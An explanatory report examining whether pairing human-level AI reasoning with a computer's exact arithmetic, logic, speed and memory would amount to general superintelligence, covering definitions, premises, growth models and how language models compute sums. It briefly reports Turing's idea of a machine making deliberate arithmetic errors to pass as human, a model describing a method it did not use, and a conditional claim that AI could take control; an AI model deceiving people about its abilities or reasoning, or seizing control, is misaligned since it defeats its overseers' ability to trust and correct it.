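# Whether combining human-level reasoning with machine arithmetic and logic could yield general superintelligence

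## The question and the terms it uses

*Superintelligence* usually means an intellect far more capable than the human one. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody calls it superintelligent. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a critique of popular beliefs about AI, points out that if the word meant only "better than people at a mental task", calculators would have qualified decades ago, and dogs would qualify too, for their success at catching drug smugglers.

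A calculator can multiply, but a person has to recognize that a problem calls for multiplication, choose the two numbers, and notice when the answer is implausible, such as a weight of four grams for a bridge. The calculator also can't learn other kinds of tasks. One argument about AI holds that a machine with these missing abilities, at about the level of an ordinary person, would be superintelligent at once, because computers already far exceed people at exact calculation, formal logic, speed and memory. On this view, reaching superintelligence would require no further breakthrough or cycle of self-improvement.

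The last clause sets the claim apart from an older and better-known one. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. In the claim examined here, superiority comes from joining human-level reasoning to machine calculation, which has existed since the first electronic computers, and no second machine is needed. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued, in a post that Asia Times republished, that the two have already been joined. In this report, a *combined system* is one that joins general reasoning of roughly human quality to a computer's exact calculation, logic, speed and memory.

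### Narrow, general, superintelligent

Calculators and the best chess programs have *narrow superiority*, which means they perform far above the human level in one kind of task. A scale that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in 2023 grades depth and breadth separately. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises it, a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90 per cent, "virtuoso" above 99 per cent, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) prints a version of the table that places the chess engine Stockfish at Level 5, the highest level for narrow systems, but calculator software at Level 0, the lowest, labelled "No AI".

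*General intelligence* is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. The literature mostly discusses it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Mark Gubrud first used in 1997 and Shane Legg coined independently in 2001. The term has never had one agreed meaning. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from generalising well "across various goals and contexts" to OpenAI's test of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The first describes an ability and the second an economic result, so a machine could plausibly meet one without the other.

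On any definition, general intelligence has parts, and a system can be strong in some and weak in others. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide it into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with the range of human scores on each faculty. This gives an *ability profile*, a list of how well the system does in each domain, instead of one overall score. They recommend measuring speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware. A system that had only reasoning at human level would still fail at things most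 people do every day, so the argument needs "human-level reasoning" to cover more than that one faculty.

*General superintelligence* is performance far above the human level in virtually all domains that matter to people. This definition closely follows those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which most later writers borrow. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term in two ways, as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance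 in "virtually all domains of interest" and as outperforming the best current minds across "many very general cognitive domains". In a lecture for Gresham College, Wilks (2019) explained that the second definition needs "many domains" to exclude machines with only narrow abilities, since computers have long outperformed people in domains "from arithmetic to chess".

However, "many" is a weaker requirement than "virtually all". A machine far better than every human at mathematics, programming and reading scientific literature, but only average at raising a child or calming a quarrel, might meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

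In 1998 Bostrom also used the name "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain that runs much faster. His 2014 book, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes this kind of speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, made of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A combined system does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its calculation is enormously fast but its reasoning may not be, so it does not closely resemble a human mind with every process sped up equally.

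*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a much stricter bar. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

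The comparison fixes technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the standard of "what humans can achieve" would otherwise keep rising. Without a fixed date, the experts could even spend their decade building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. The experts still have computers, which were already common in 2010, so they can use machine arithmetic too.

How much the combination has to contribute depends heavily on which of these definitions one picks. A reasoner at the median human level with a perfect calculator attached would have to outperform the best negotiators and the wisest judges to meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, and their advantage over other people has little to do with arithmetic. It would have to outperform an entire research field to meet the DeepMind definition. Genewein and colleagues say that the first AGI will already be superhuman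 on many tasks, because current models are, which is close to the first half of the argument. But they place a wide gap between such a system and ASI. Within that gap is a machine that performs at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks, and they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Someone who starts from expert-level reasoning and accepts this looser definition has much less left to prove.

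### Exact arithmetic and formal logic

Exact arithmetic is calculation in which every digit of the result is correct. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes a hundred single-digit products, followed by a long addition with carries, and one slip anywhere spoils the answer. People slip because they must hold intermediate results in a small and leaky working memory. A computer stores each number as a row of switches that are either on or off, and the rule for adding two such digits fits in a handful of transistors: one plus one gives zero, carry one. The circuit applies the same rule every time, and a modern processor does this billions of times a second. For numbers too long for one row of switches, software splits them into pieces and handles the carries between the pieces. (Computers also do a great deal of rounded arithmetic, in which 0.1 plus 0.2 typically comes out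 very slightly different from 0.3. Exactness is something a programmer has to choose.)

Formal logic reduces inference to rules that can be followed mechanically, as the school method does for multiplication. In formal logic, an argument is valid because of its form. From "if P then Q" and "P" one may write down "Q", whether P is about rain or prime numbers. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either a starting assumption (an axiom) or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A machine can check such a proof by comparing strings of symbols, without understanding what they mean.

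Finding a proof is different from checking one. If ten moves are available at every step, a proof thirty steps long is one sequence among 10<sup>30</sup>, far too many to try one after another. Computers are very good at checking proofs, but they can search for one effectively only after somebody has narrowed the search. The four-colour theorem is an example. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and it resisted proof until the 1970s. Mathematicians then reduced the problem to a very large number of separate cases and had a computer check them.

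Smith remarks that a century ago the popular idea of intelligence would probably have included quick calculation and a good memory, and that people stopped counting these once machines had them. There is some truth in this, but the four-colour proof suggests that people also had a better reason than wounded pride, because they could hand calculation over entirely to machines and still do the rest of the thinking themselves.

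### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

Many comparisons of brains and computers begin with frequency. Bostrom's 2014 book puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second (200 Hz) and the rate of a modern processor at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million. This ratio does not by itself show that a machine with human-level reasoning would think ten million times faster than a person.

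The conclusion does not follow, partly because a brain does a great many slow things at once. Bostrom's 1998 estimate multiplies about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He also cited a figure of 10<sup>14</sup> that the roboticist Hans Moravec had derived from the retina. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post that uses hardware figures from about 2024, works with 10<sup>15</sup> and equates that with a single H100, then Nvidia's newest chip for machine learning. Measured by total operations, the ten-million-fold lead disappears. These estimates are loose (Bostrom's two differ by a factor of a thousand), but they show that the comparison depends heavily on what one counts.

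The post also traces the delays through a working language model. One tick of a chip's clock lasts about a nanosecond, too short for any useful operation to finish. The basic operation of a neural network is multiplying two large tables of numbers. On the older A100 chip, a multiplication that makes good use of the hardware takes at least about 100 microseconds, a hundred thousand times longer than a tick. A typical large model performs about 200 of these in sequence, so a single pass takes about 20 milliseconds. Each pass yields one *token*, a word or a fragment of a word, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second, or perhaps 20 words, compared with about one word a second for a person typing quickly.

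That is a lead of twenty to one. A reply in the discussion under the post points out that the computer's lead at multiplying 32-bit integers is ten billion to one or more. Both gaps exist in the same combined system, and the argument is much less plausible if one uses the second figure to describe the first gap.

The limit of 50 tokens a second applies only to one line of thought. The same hardware can serve many requests at once, so a machine can pursue many lines in parallel, while a person can pursue one. The figures also apply only to a particular generation of chips. Another participant in the discussion argued that dedicated circuits for every connection in the network could run such a model about a million times faster than a brain, though they would need a huge amount of silicon. Others called this speculative, because signals need time to cross so much hardware. The relevant measure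 of thinking speed is still how long the system takes to finish a given piece of work, not its clock frequency.

### The parts of a combined system

In most current combined systems, the reasoning comes from a *language model*, a neural network trained to continue text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, then the system adds one of these tokens to the passage and repeats the process. Training on a vast body of writing produced models that can answer questions, draft contracts and write programs. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), sees this breadth as what distinguishes language models from landmarks such as AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which each had a single purpose. Generating each token takes billions of multiplications, but the hardware performs them to compute probabilities, not to work out a sum that a user has typed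 in.

A language model can hand arithmetic to an outside program, such as a calculator or a code interpreter, by making a *tool call*. The model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the program and puts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Ordinary software does the calculation, so it is as reliable as that software.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is the corresponding tool for logic. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the assistant's formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. An accepted proof can still fail to establish the intended theorem if the formal statement differs from what its author meant.

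*Verifier* is a wider term that covers any procedure for telling correct answers from wrong ones, even imperfectly. A proof assistant is nearly perfect. A set of tests for a computer program misses some faults, and a language model that grades another model's essays misses more. Verifiers matter because a system that is right once in a hundred attempts becomes useful if something can reliably pick out the correct attempt.

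The *harness* is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Smith's post describes one at Google, in which the company's model Gemini proposes a mathematical expression, writes code to test it, reads the error messages and corrects itself. People step in only when something promising turns up. The harness runs the model, the tool calls and the verifier in a loop.

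Whether to count the harness as part of the intelligence being measured is a choice. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings private, the components may be hard to separate, and the human brain has modules of its own. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Anyone who makes the argument about combined systems has to accept that consequence, because they are counting the calculator as part of the machine.

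## The argument, premise by premise

People who make this argument usually give it in a sentence or two. In full, it has four premises:

1. Computers already far exceed people at exact calculation, formal logic, speed and memory.
2. A machine can reach roughly the human level at the rest of thinking, such as using language, recognising patterns, planning and judging.
3. Engineers can join the two in one system without loss, so that each half works as well as it did alone.
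4. A system with both halves performs far above the human level in virtually all domains that matter to people.

If all four premises are true, the first machine to reason about as well as a person will become a general superintelligence as soon as someone connects it to an ordinary computer.

Hardly anyone disputes that computers are better than people at calculation and recall, although their lead in logic is mostly in checking proofs, and their lead in speed depends on what one measures. The disagreement about human-level reasoning is mainly over when machines reach it. Noah Smith thinks they already have, while Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Few people discuss the claim that human-level reasoning can be combined with machine abilities without loss. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, but many versions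 omit it, as though it followed from the other three.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes an image from Hans Moravec that makes the conclusion look natural. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and the progress of computers to a slow flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, which flooded first. Theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. When the water covers the highest peak, machines only just equal people there, but the lowlands are already deep underwater. The image does not show how much of the land is low. If most of what people care about lies close to the peaks, a machine at that point would be slightly better than people at most things and vastly better at arithmetic.

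### Who has argued it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. They would then combine the strengths of human and machine intelligence, a combination he called "formidable". The human strengths he lists include pattern recognition, learning from experience and language, and building mental models to run "what-if" experiments. The machine strengths he lists are exact recall of billions of facts, the ability to repeat skills at high speed without tiring, and, perhaps most important, very fast sharing of knowledge.

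Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) repeats his claim that computers comparable to humans "will necessarily soar past" the human level. The reason he gives there is that machines can share what they learn, which has nothing to do with arithmetic. A person who has learned French can't transfer that knowledge directly to a friend's brain, because it consists of patterns of connections and chemical concentrations that nobody can copy quickly. A machine could pass on what it has learned to billions of other machines at once.

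If one machine learns French and its knowledge is copied to a billion others, none of them will speak it better than the first. Copying does give each machine more breadth, because it can also receive the law, immunology and music theory that others have learned, which is more than any person could know. But a machine that is merely competent in every subject is still less capable than the best specialist in each, unless knowing many subjects also makes it better at any one of them.

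Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of a 2011 online book, lists five advantages that machines have over human brains. Signals travel along a human nerve fibre at 75 metres a second, and in a machine they travel about four million times faster. A machine can run long computations in sequence, whereas a brain can't rapidly perform any that needs more than about a hundred successive steps. A machine can also be as large as a building or a city. It can be more rational, meaning that its beliefs and choices come closer to what probability theory recommends, and it can inspect and edit its own program. Muehlhauser returned to the theme with Anna Salamon in 2012.

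Signal speed is a poor guide to thinking speed, for the same reasons as clock frequency. The item on rationality refers to agents built around explicit probability calculations, whereas language models learn from human writing and work differently. More importantly, Muehlhauser's chapter uses arithmetic only as an analogy. He argues that machines have far surpassed people at arithmetic, and that there is no reason in principle why they could not do so at general reasoning "by a similar margin". That conclusion is about machines whose reasoning is itself superhuman, so it doesn't support the idea that human-level reasoning plus superhuman arithmetic would be enough.

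The most recent list comes from Genewein and colleagues, who set out six advantages of digital over biological intelligence in a table:

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power can make one line of thought faster or allow more of them in parallel.
- **Working memory and memorization.** Models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
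- **Substrate independence.** A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Lossless replication.** Operators can copy a system together with everything it has experienced, and stop, restore or multiply it as they need.
- **Sharing of experience.** One copy can learn from the records of another, and identical copies can even pool the numerical adjustments by which they learn.

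Exact arithmetic and formal logic are not among the six advantages. Genewein and colleagues may still consider them important, since they chose advantages that grow with computing power, and a correct sum can't become more correct. But the omission suggests that a machine's continuing gains over people would come from other advantages. Three of the six (speed of input, speed of thought, and memory) would be useful in almost any intellectual work. The other three mostly concern how many machines there are and how they learn from one another.

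Yampolskiy instead argues for superintelligence from definitions. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans are not general in this sense, and he uses an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun to show why. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A general AI would have no such limits. It would include the abilities of every possible narrow AI, so Yampolskiy concludes that it would already equal a superintelligence in capability, and that the debate over how fast general AI would become superintelligent resolves "from definitions".

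If one grants the definition, the conclusion follows almost automatically. But someone who builds a machine that reasons like a person and connects it to a calculator still has to show that it can learn everything any agent can learn. By Yampolskiy's own account, human-level AI falls short of that.

Smith's early 2026 essay in Asia Times states most plainly that the combination already exists. In his view, computers had most of what superintelligence requires before 2022, and people supplied the rest: language, concepts and pattern recognition. Language models now supply these "well enough", and he thinks their arrival may have been a "last mile" event. As a result, he argues, a single system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, work as an expert in every subject at once, and work on a proof without sleeping. He also allows that AI may never get much better than people at judgement,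 taste and intuition, because people may already be close to the best possible.

### A profile with four domains

An invented example shows what the first three premises establish on their own. It scores performance in four domains: arithmetic, formal logic, designing an experiment, and negotiation. A typical person scores 1 in each. A computer running ordinary software, with no person directing it, scores 1,000 in arithmetic and logic, an arbitrary figure meaning "far above human". It scores 0 in designing an experiment and negotiation because it can't begin either task. The human-level reasoner scores 1 in all four.

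| Domain | Computer alone | Human-level reasoner | Better of the two | Calculation also helps the reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Formal logic | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Designing an experiment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Negotiation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Suppose the combined system uses whichever half is better in each domain. If *c* is the computer's score and *h* the reasoner's, the combined score is *s* = max(*c*, *h*). The system is then superhuman in two domains and human-level in two. It never does worse than a typical person and sometimes does far better, but it is not a general superintelligence, and the first three premises do not imply that it is one.

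An average score can hide a system's weaknesses. The better-of-two system averages 500.5 across the four domains. An exceptionally gifted person who scores 10 in each domain averages only 10, but is ten times better at experiments and at negotiation. Yampolskiy uses this kind of average to argue that modern AI may already be smarter than any human. He writes that an agent with all the abilities of 2020's narrow systems would, on average, outperform any person across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. But most possible problems interest nobody, so a system could outperform people on this average and still be a poor doctor.

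The "no free lunch" theorem poses a further difficulty for averaging over all possible problems. Yampolskiy, quoting the AI researcher François Chollet, describes it as showing that any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy replies that an agent that can choose among many algorithms escapes the theorem. This is doubtful, because a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Chollet gives a better answer. He points out that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, while the problems that arise in the actual universe are a small and special selection.

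Counting domains has a similar weakness, because the count depends on how someone divides them. If the table had separate rows for multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms, the same machine would be superhuman in five domains out of seven. "Virtually all domains that matter to people" is a sensible standard only if the list reflects what people do with their intelligence, and most of that involves other people, physical things or unclear goals.

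The fourth premise therefore depends on *complementarity*, meaning that the two halves together do better than either does alone, or *s* > max(*c*, *h*). The margin must also be wide in most of the domains where *c* is zero, because there the better-of-two rule leaves the system at the human level. The last column of the table shows a mild case, in which calculation makes the system a much better designer of experiments but only a slightly better negotiator. Even then, the small gain in negotiation leaves the claim to general superintelligence weak. The column also compares the machine with an unaided person, and Chollet replies that people can use the same tools.

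### Where the extra performance could come from

A computer that scores zero on a whole task may still do part of it very well. In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, for example, somebody has to choose the drug, the patients and the measurement, and then calculate how many patients to recruit. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 10 units and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 units at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the standard formula gives about 63 patients in each group. For a difference of 2.5 units, it gives about 251. Guessing wrong can waste years, so exact calculation clearly improves the design, but it doesn't establish whether the drug was worth testing. The parts of the task that calculation can't do limit the total gain.

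A larger gain comes from trying many things. Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes applying 20 known techniques to each of 1,000 open problems. No human mathematician would make all 20,000 attempts, most of which would be dull and nearly all of which would fail. Paul Erdős left about 1,179 conjectures, and Smith reports that within a few months AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved. In most of those cases, the tools helped by providing a powerful literature search. In at least two, a language model produced an original and valid proof with little human input. Later systems have gone further. Genewein and colleagues cite one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them formalized in Lean.

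Smith's example from biology is closer to the third row of the table. Researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo, where it proposed experiments, received the results and decided what to try next. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40 per cent. A commentator whom Smith quotes estimates that a human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000 in each round. At that rate, the researcher would need 17 to 25 years to complete one round.

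This is good evidence that machine speed can raise performance at a task that a conventional computer couldn't do alone. It is harder to tell how much the reasoning contributed, because Smith doesn't compare the result with that of a simple automated search that also tests 6,000 combinations a round. The example also depends on favourable conditions, since the laboratory could run thousands of trials in parallel and measure after each one whether the protein had become cheaper. Mathematical proofs are similar in that a person or a proof assistant can check them.

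A company negotiating with a supplier can't make 6,000 different offers and keep the best reply, because the supplier answers at human speed, remembers earlier offers and soon loses patience. Exact calculation helps determine what each clause of a contract is worth, but guessing what the supplier will accept, or when to stop pushing, still depends on the reasoner, which remains at human level.

Memory could also help a machine connect distant fields. In an update to the essay, Smith quotes a reader, Marian Kechlibar, on Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles did most of the work on the proof, but it relied on Gerhard Frey's observation that if the theorem were false, one could construct a certain kind of elliptic curve that should not exist. This observation connected two distant parts of mathematics. Kechlibar says such connections are rare because mathematicians specialize in tiny subfields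 and know little of the others. A machine with all the subfields in memory has a better chance of finding the next connection, but it still has to recognize that two facts are related, which is much harder than storing them.

Smith claims only a weaker form of the fourth premise. He says that talking with Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. Smith expects AI to be similar. He defends the word "superintelligent" by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which have better working memory and do better at some game theory. Humans still took over the planet, so on this view an intelligence can dominate without being better at everything.

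The comparison with chimpanzees shows that uneven abilities can be decisive. But humans probably owe their position to language, planning and cooperation in large groups, which are closer to negotiation than to arithmetic, so Smith's example supports the argument less than it would if humans had overtaken chimpanzees through arithmetic. Smith also makes his claim about domination conditional, betting that AI could take control today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and fully automated production of AI.

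### Whether the halves join without loss

A program that imitates human thought can't use the arithmetic in its own circuits until engineers build a connection, such as a tool call. Yampolskiy opens his paper with an imaginary example. A company announces a human-level AI, and a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913. The machine fails, and its makers explain that most people can't do this either, so a faithful human-level AI shouldn't be able to.

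The better-of-two rule also depends on the reasoner always using its tools at the right moments. Suppose that a system sends 95 out of every 100 multiplications to a calculator and attempts the other five itself, getting half of those right. Its accuracy on a single multiplication is 97.5 per cent. If a task needs 40 multiplications, the chance that all are correct is 0.975 to the power of 40, or about 36 per cent, even though the calculator makes no mistakes. This is an engineering fault that better training or a stricter harness could reduce, but a system can't keep the full precision of its calculator if it sometimes misjudges when to use it.

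The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence makes a deeper objection, which Genewein and colleagues summarise. People can process far more information than they can take in or give out. Lawrence measures this by dividing a system's internal processing capacity by its rate of input and output, and the ratio is very high for humans. Because people can't pass on everything they know, they have to compress it into concepts, and they need rich internal models of the world and of one another to interpret the little they hear. A machine with fast input and output has less need to do this, so it may never form such abstractions, or may form quite different ones.

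If Lawrence is right, the third premise is doubtful, because speed and memory would partly undermine the reasoning they are supposed to assist. A student who can look up every worked example has less reason to find the principle behind them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give large models some grasp of human abstractions, so a machine may acquire concepts without having to invent them. They leave open whether this is enough. Such concepts would probably serve well in established fields. The harder case is research that needs a concept nobody has formed yet, which is also where people most hope for superhuman results.

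### Why the argument doesn't need self-improvement

In Good's 1965 paper, which Kurzweil quotes, the intelligence explosion starts from an "ultraintelligent machine" that already far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, including designing machines. The combination argument covers only how that first machine could come to exist.

Joining a reasoner to a computer raises performance once, and it stays at the new level until somebody improves one of the parts, whereas in self-improvement the size of each gain depends on earlier gains. If capability *x* grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, growth is exponential. If more capable machines also shorten the time between improvements, growth might instead follow d*x*/d*t* = *kx*<sup>2</sup>. Starting from *x*<sub>0</sub>, the solution is *x* = *x*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kx*<sub>0</sub>*t*), which becomes infinite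 at *t* = 1/(*kx*<sub>0</sub>). With *x*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *k* = 0.1 per year, that takes ten years.

Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI in 1985, and cite the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 analysis among the many works on a rapid take-off. They describe sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it reaches infinity, resulting in an S-shaped curve.

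The combination argument does not need this assumption. Someone who thinks that research gets harder as it advances, or that new chip factories will always take years to build, has a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion but no reason yet to doubt that a reasoner with a computer attached would be superintelligent. However, the combined system has to be far above people in virtually all domains on the day it is switched on, whereas successors to Good's first machine can extend its lead.

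Writers often mix the argument from combined strengths with the argument from self-improvement. Muehlhauser's list, for example, ends with the ability to edit one's own program, which is a form of self-improvement. Kurzweil separates the two more, first describing the combination of human and machine strengths and then adding that machines able to do engineering will have access to their own designs and can improve them in a cycle.

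Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from human-level AI to their very demanding standard of superintelligence: greater scale, new technical paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. Their human-level AI is software and has the digital advantages from the start, so connecting it to an ordinary computer is not a separate route.

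## How a language model gets access to exact arithmetic

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and guessed that it might not. Brain cells perform elaborate calculations all the time, but a person can't feed the prices on a grocery bill directly into those cells and read off the total, because thoughts form at a higher level that has no access to the machinery beneath it. Hofstadter expected a thinking program to have the same limitation. Its idea of the number two would be a concept with many associations, like a person's, rather than a pair of binary digits ready for adding.

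Alan Turing assumed that a machine able to hold a conversation would also be exact at arithmetic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed his conversational test and considered the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine by setting it sums, because its answers would be too accurate. He replied that a machine built for the test would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for 34,957 plus 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

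Language models make unplanned mistakes in arithmetic, as Hofstadter predicted, although the chips they run on almost never do. Turing was thinking of a machine whose programmer could send any sum straight to the arithmetic unit, but a language model develops its procedure for adding during training, without anyone writing it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can now partly trace that procedure. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "36+59=". The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that respond to a recognisable property, then mapped which features drive which others.

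Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path handles only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

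This differs from the school method because nothing in it carries a one from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried one. The model had learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Its explanation imitates those that people have written, so it doesn't show how the model got the answer.

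The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, even though no sum is visible in the text. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature has the function they attribute to it. The example also shows an advantage of having arithmetic inside the model, which is that the model can use it when nobody has asked for a calculation.

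Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three older or smaller models and found a more geometrical version of the same idea. These models represent each number by its position along a line and on several circles, like the hands of a clock, which together form a helix. The coordinates of a number *a* are *a* and, for each circle, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), where *T* is how far one counts before the hand returns to its starting point. The circles that mattered most had *T* equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100.

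Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle. On the circle of ten, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn, or 216 degrees, and 59 at nine tenths, or 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of a hundred, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, some components copy the two helices to the position where the answer will appear, others combine them, and later layers read off the result.

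Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by removing it from the model's internal state. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. The fit was poorer for some other tasks, such as division without remainders, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Both methods can produce wrong answers in a way that a processor's on-or-off switches don't. For example, an angle that is slightly off can point to the neighbouring number. A pocket calculator would get all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, but GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

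### How far models get without tools

Multiplication is harder because it has many intermediate steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then the strongest model available to the public, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. They argued that models match parts of a problem to parts seen in training instead of carrying out the whole procedure, so errors accumulate as problems get longer.

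Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most current models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written working. Five-digit multiplication without working was still beyond the most capable models the paper covers.

Writing out intermediate results raises the limit on the arithmetic a model can do, because the model can read them again when it produces later tokens, much as a person uses paper. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are correct.

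| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% |
| Mean of a list | 33.2% | 73.8% |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% |
| Exponentiation | 2.4% | 46.8% |

GPT-5 at full effort is close to reliable at multiplication, but it still miscalculates about two-thirds of standard deviations, even though the formula is standard. Other models gained less from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on multiplication rose from 20.6 to only 42.2 per cent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that frontier models stay above 50 per cent accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy drops sharply at four digits and every model tested fails at fifteen.

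A language model can make a mistake at any step it writes out. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 using long multiplication. It correctly finds that 9 times 62 is 558 and that 70 times 62 is 4,340, but adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Further training corrected this answer. Training makes such mistakes rarer, but it doesn't turn the model into an adding circuit.

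The pattern of errors fits what researchers have seen inside the models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to do without tools, and the models got between 25 and 61 per cent right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. A model that keeps track of rough size and of whether a digit is odd or even, but loses the exact digit, would make errors like these. However, the odd-even effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the models from Meta and Google.

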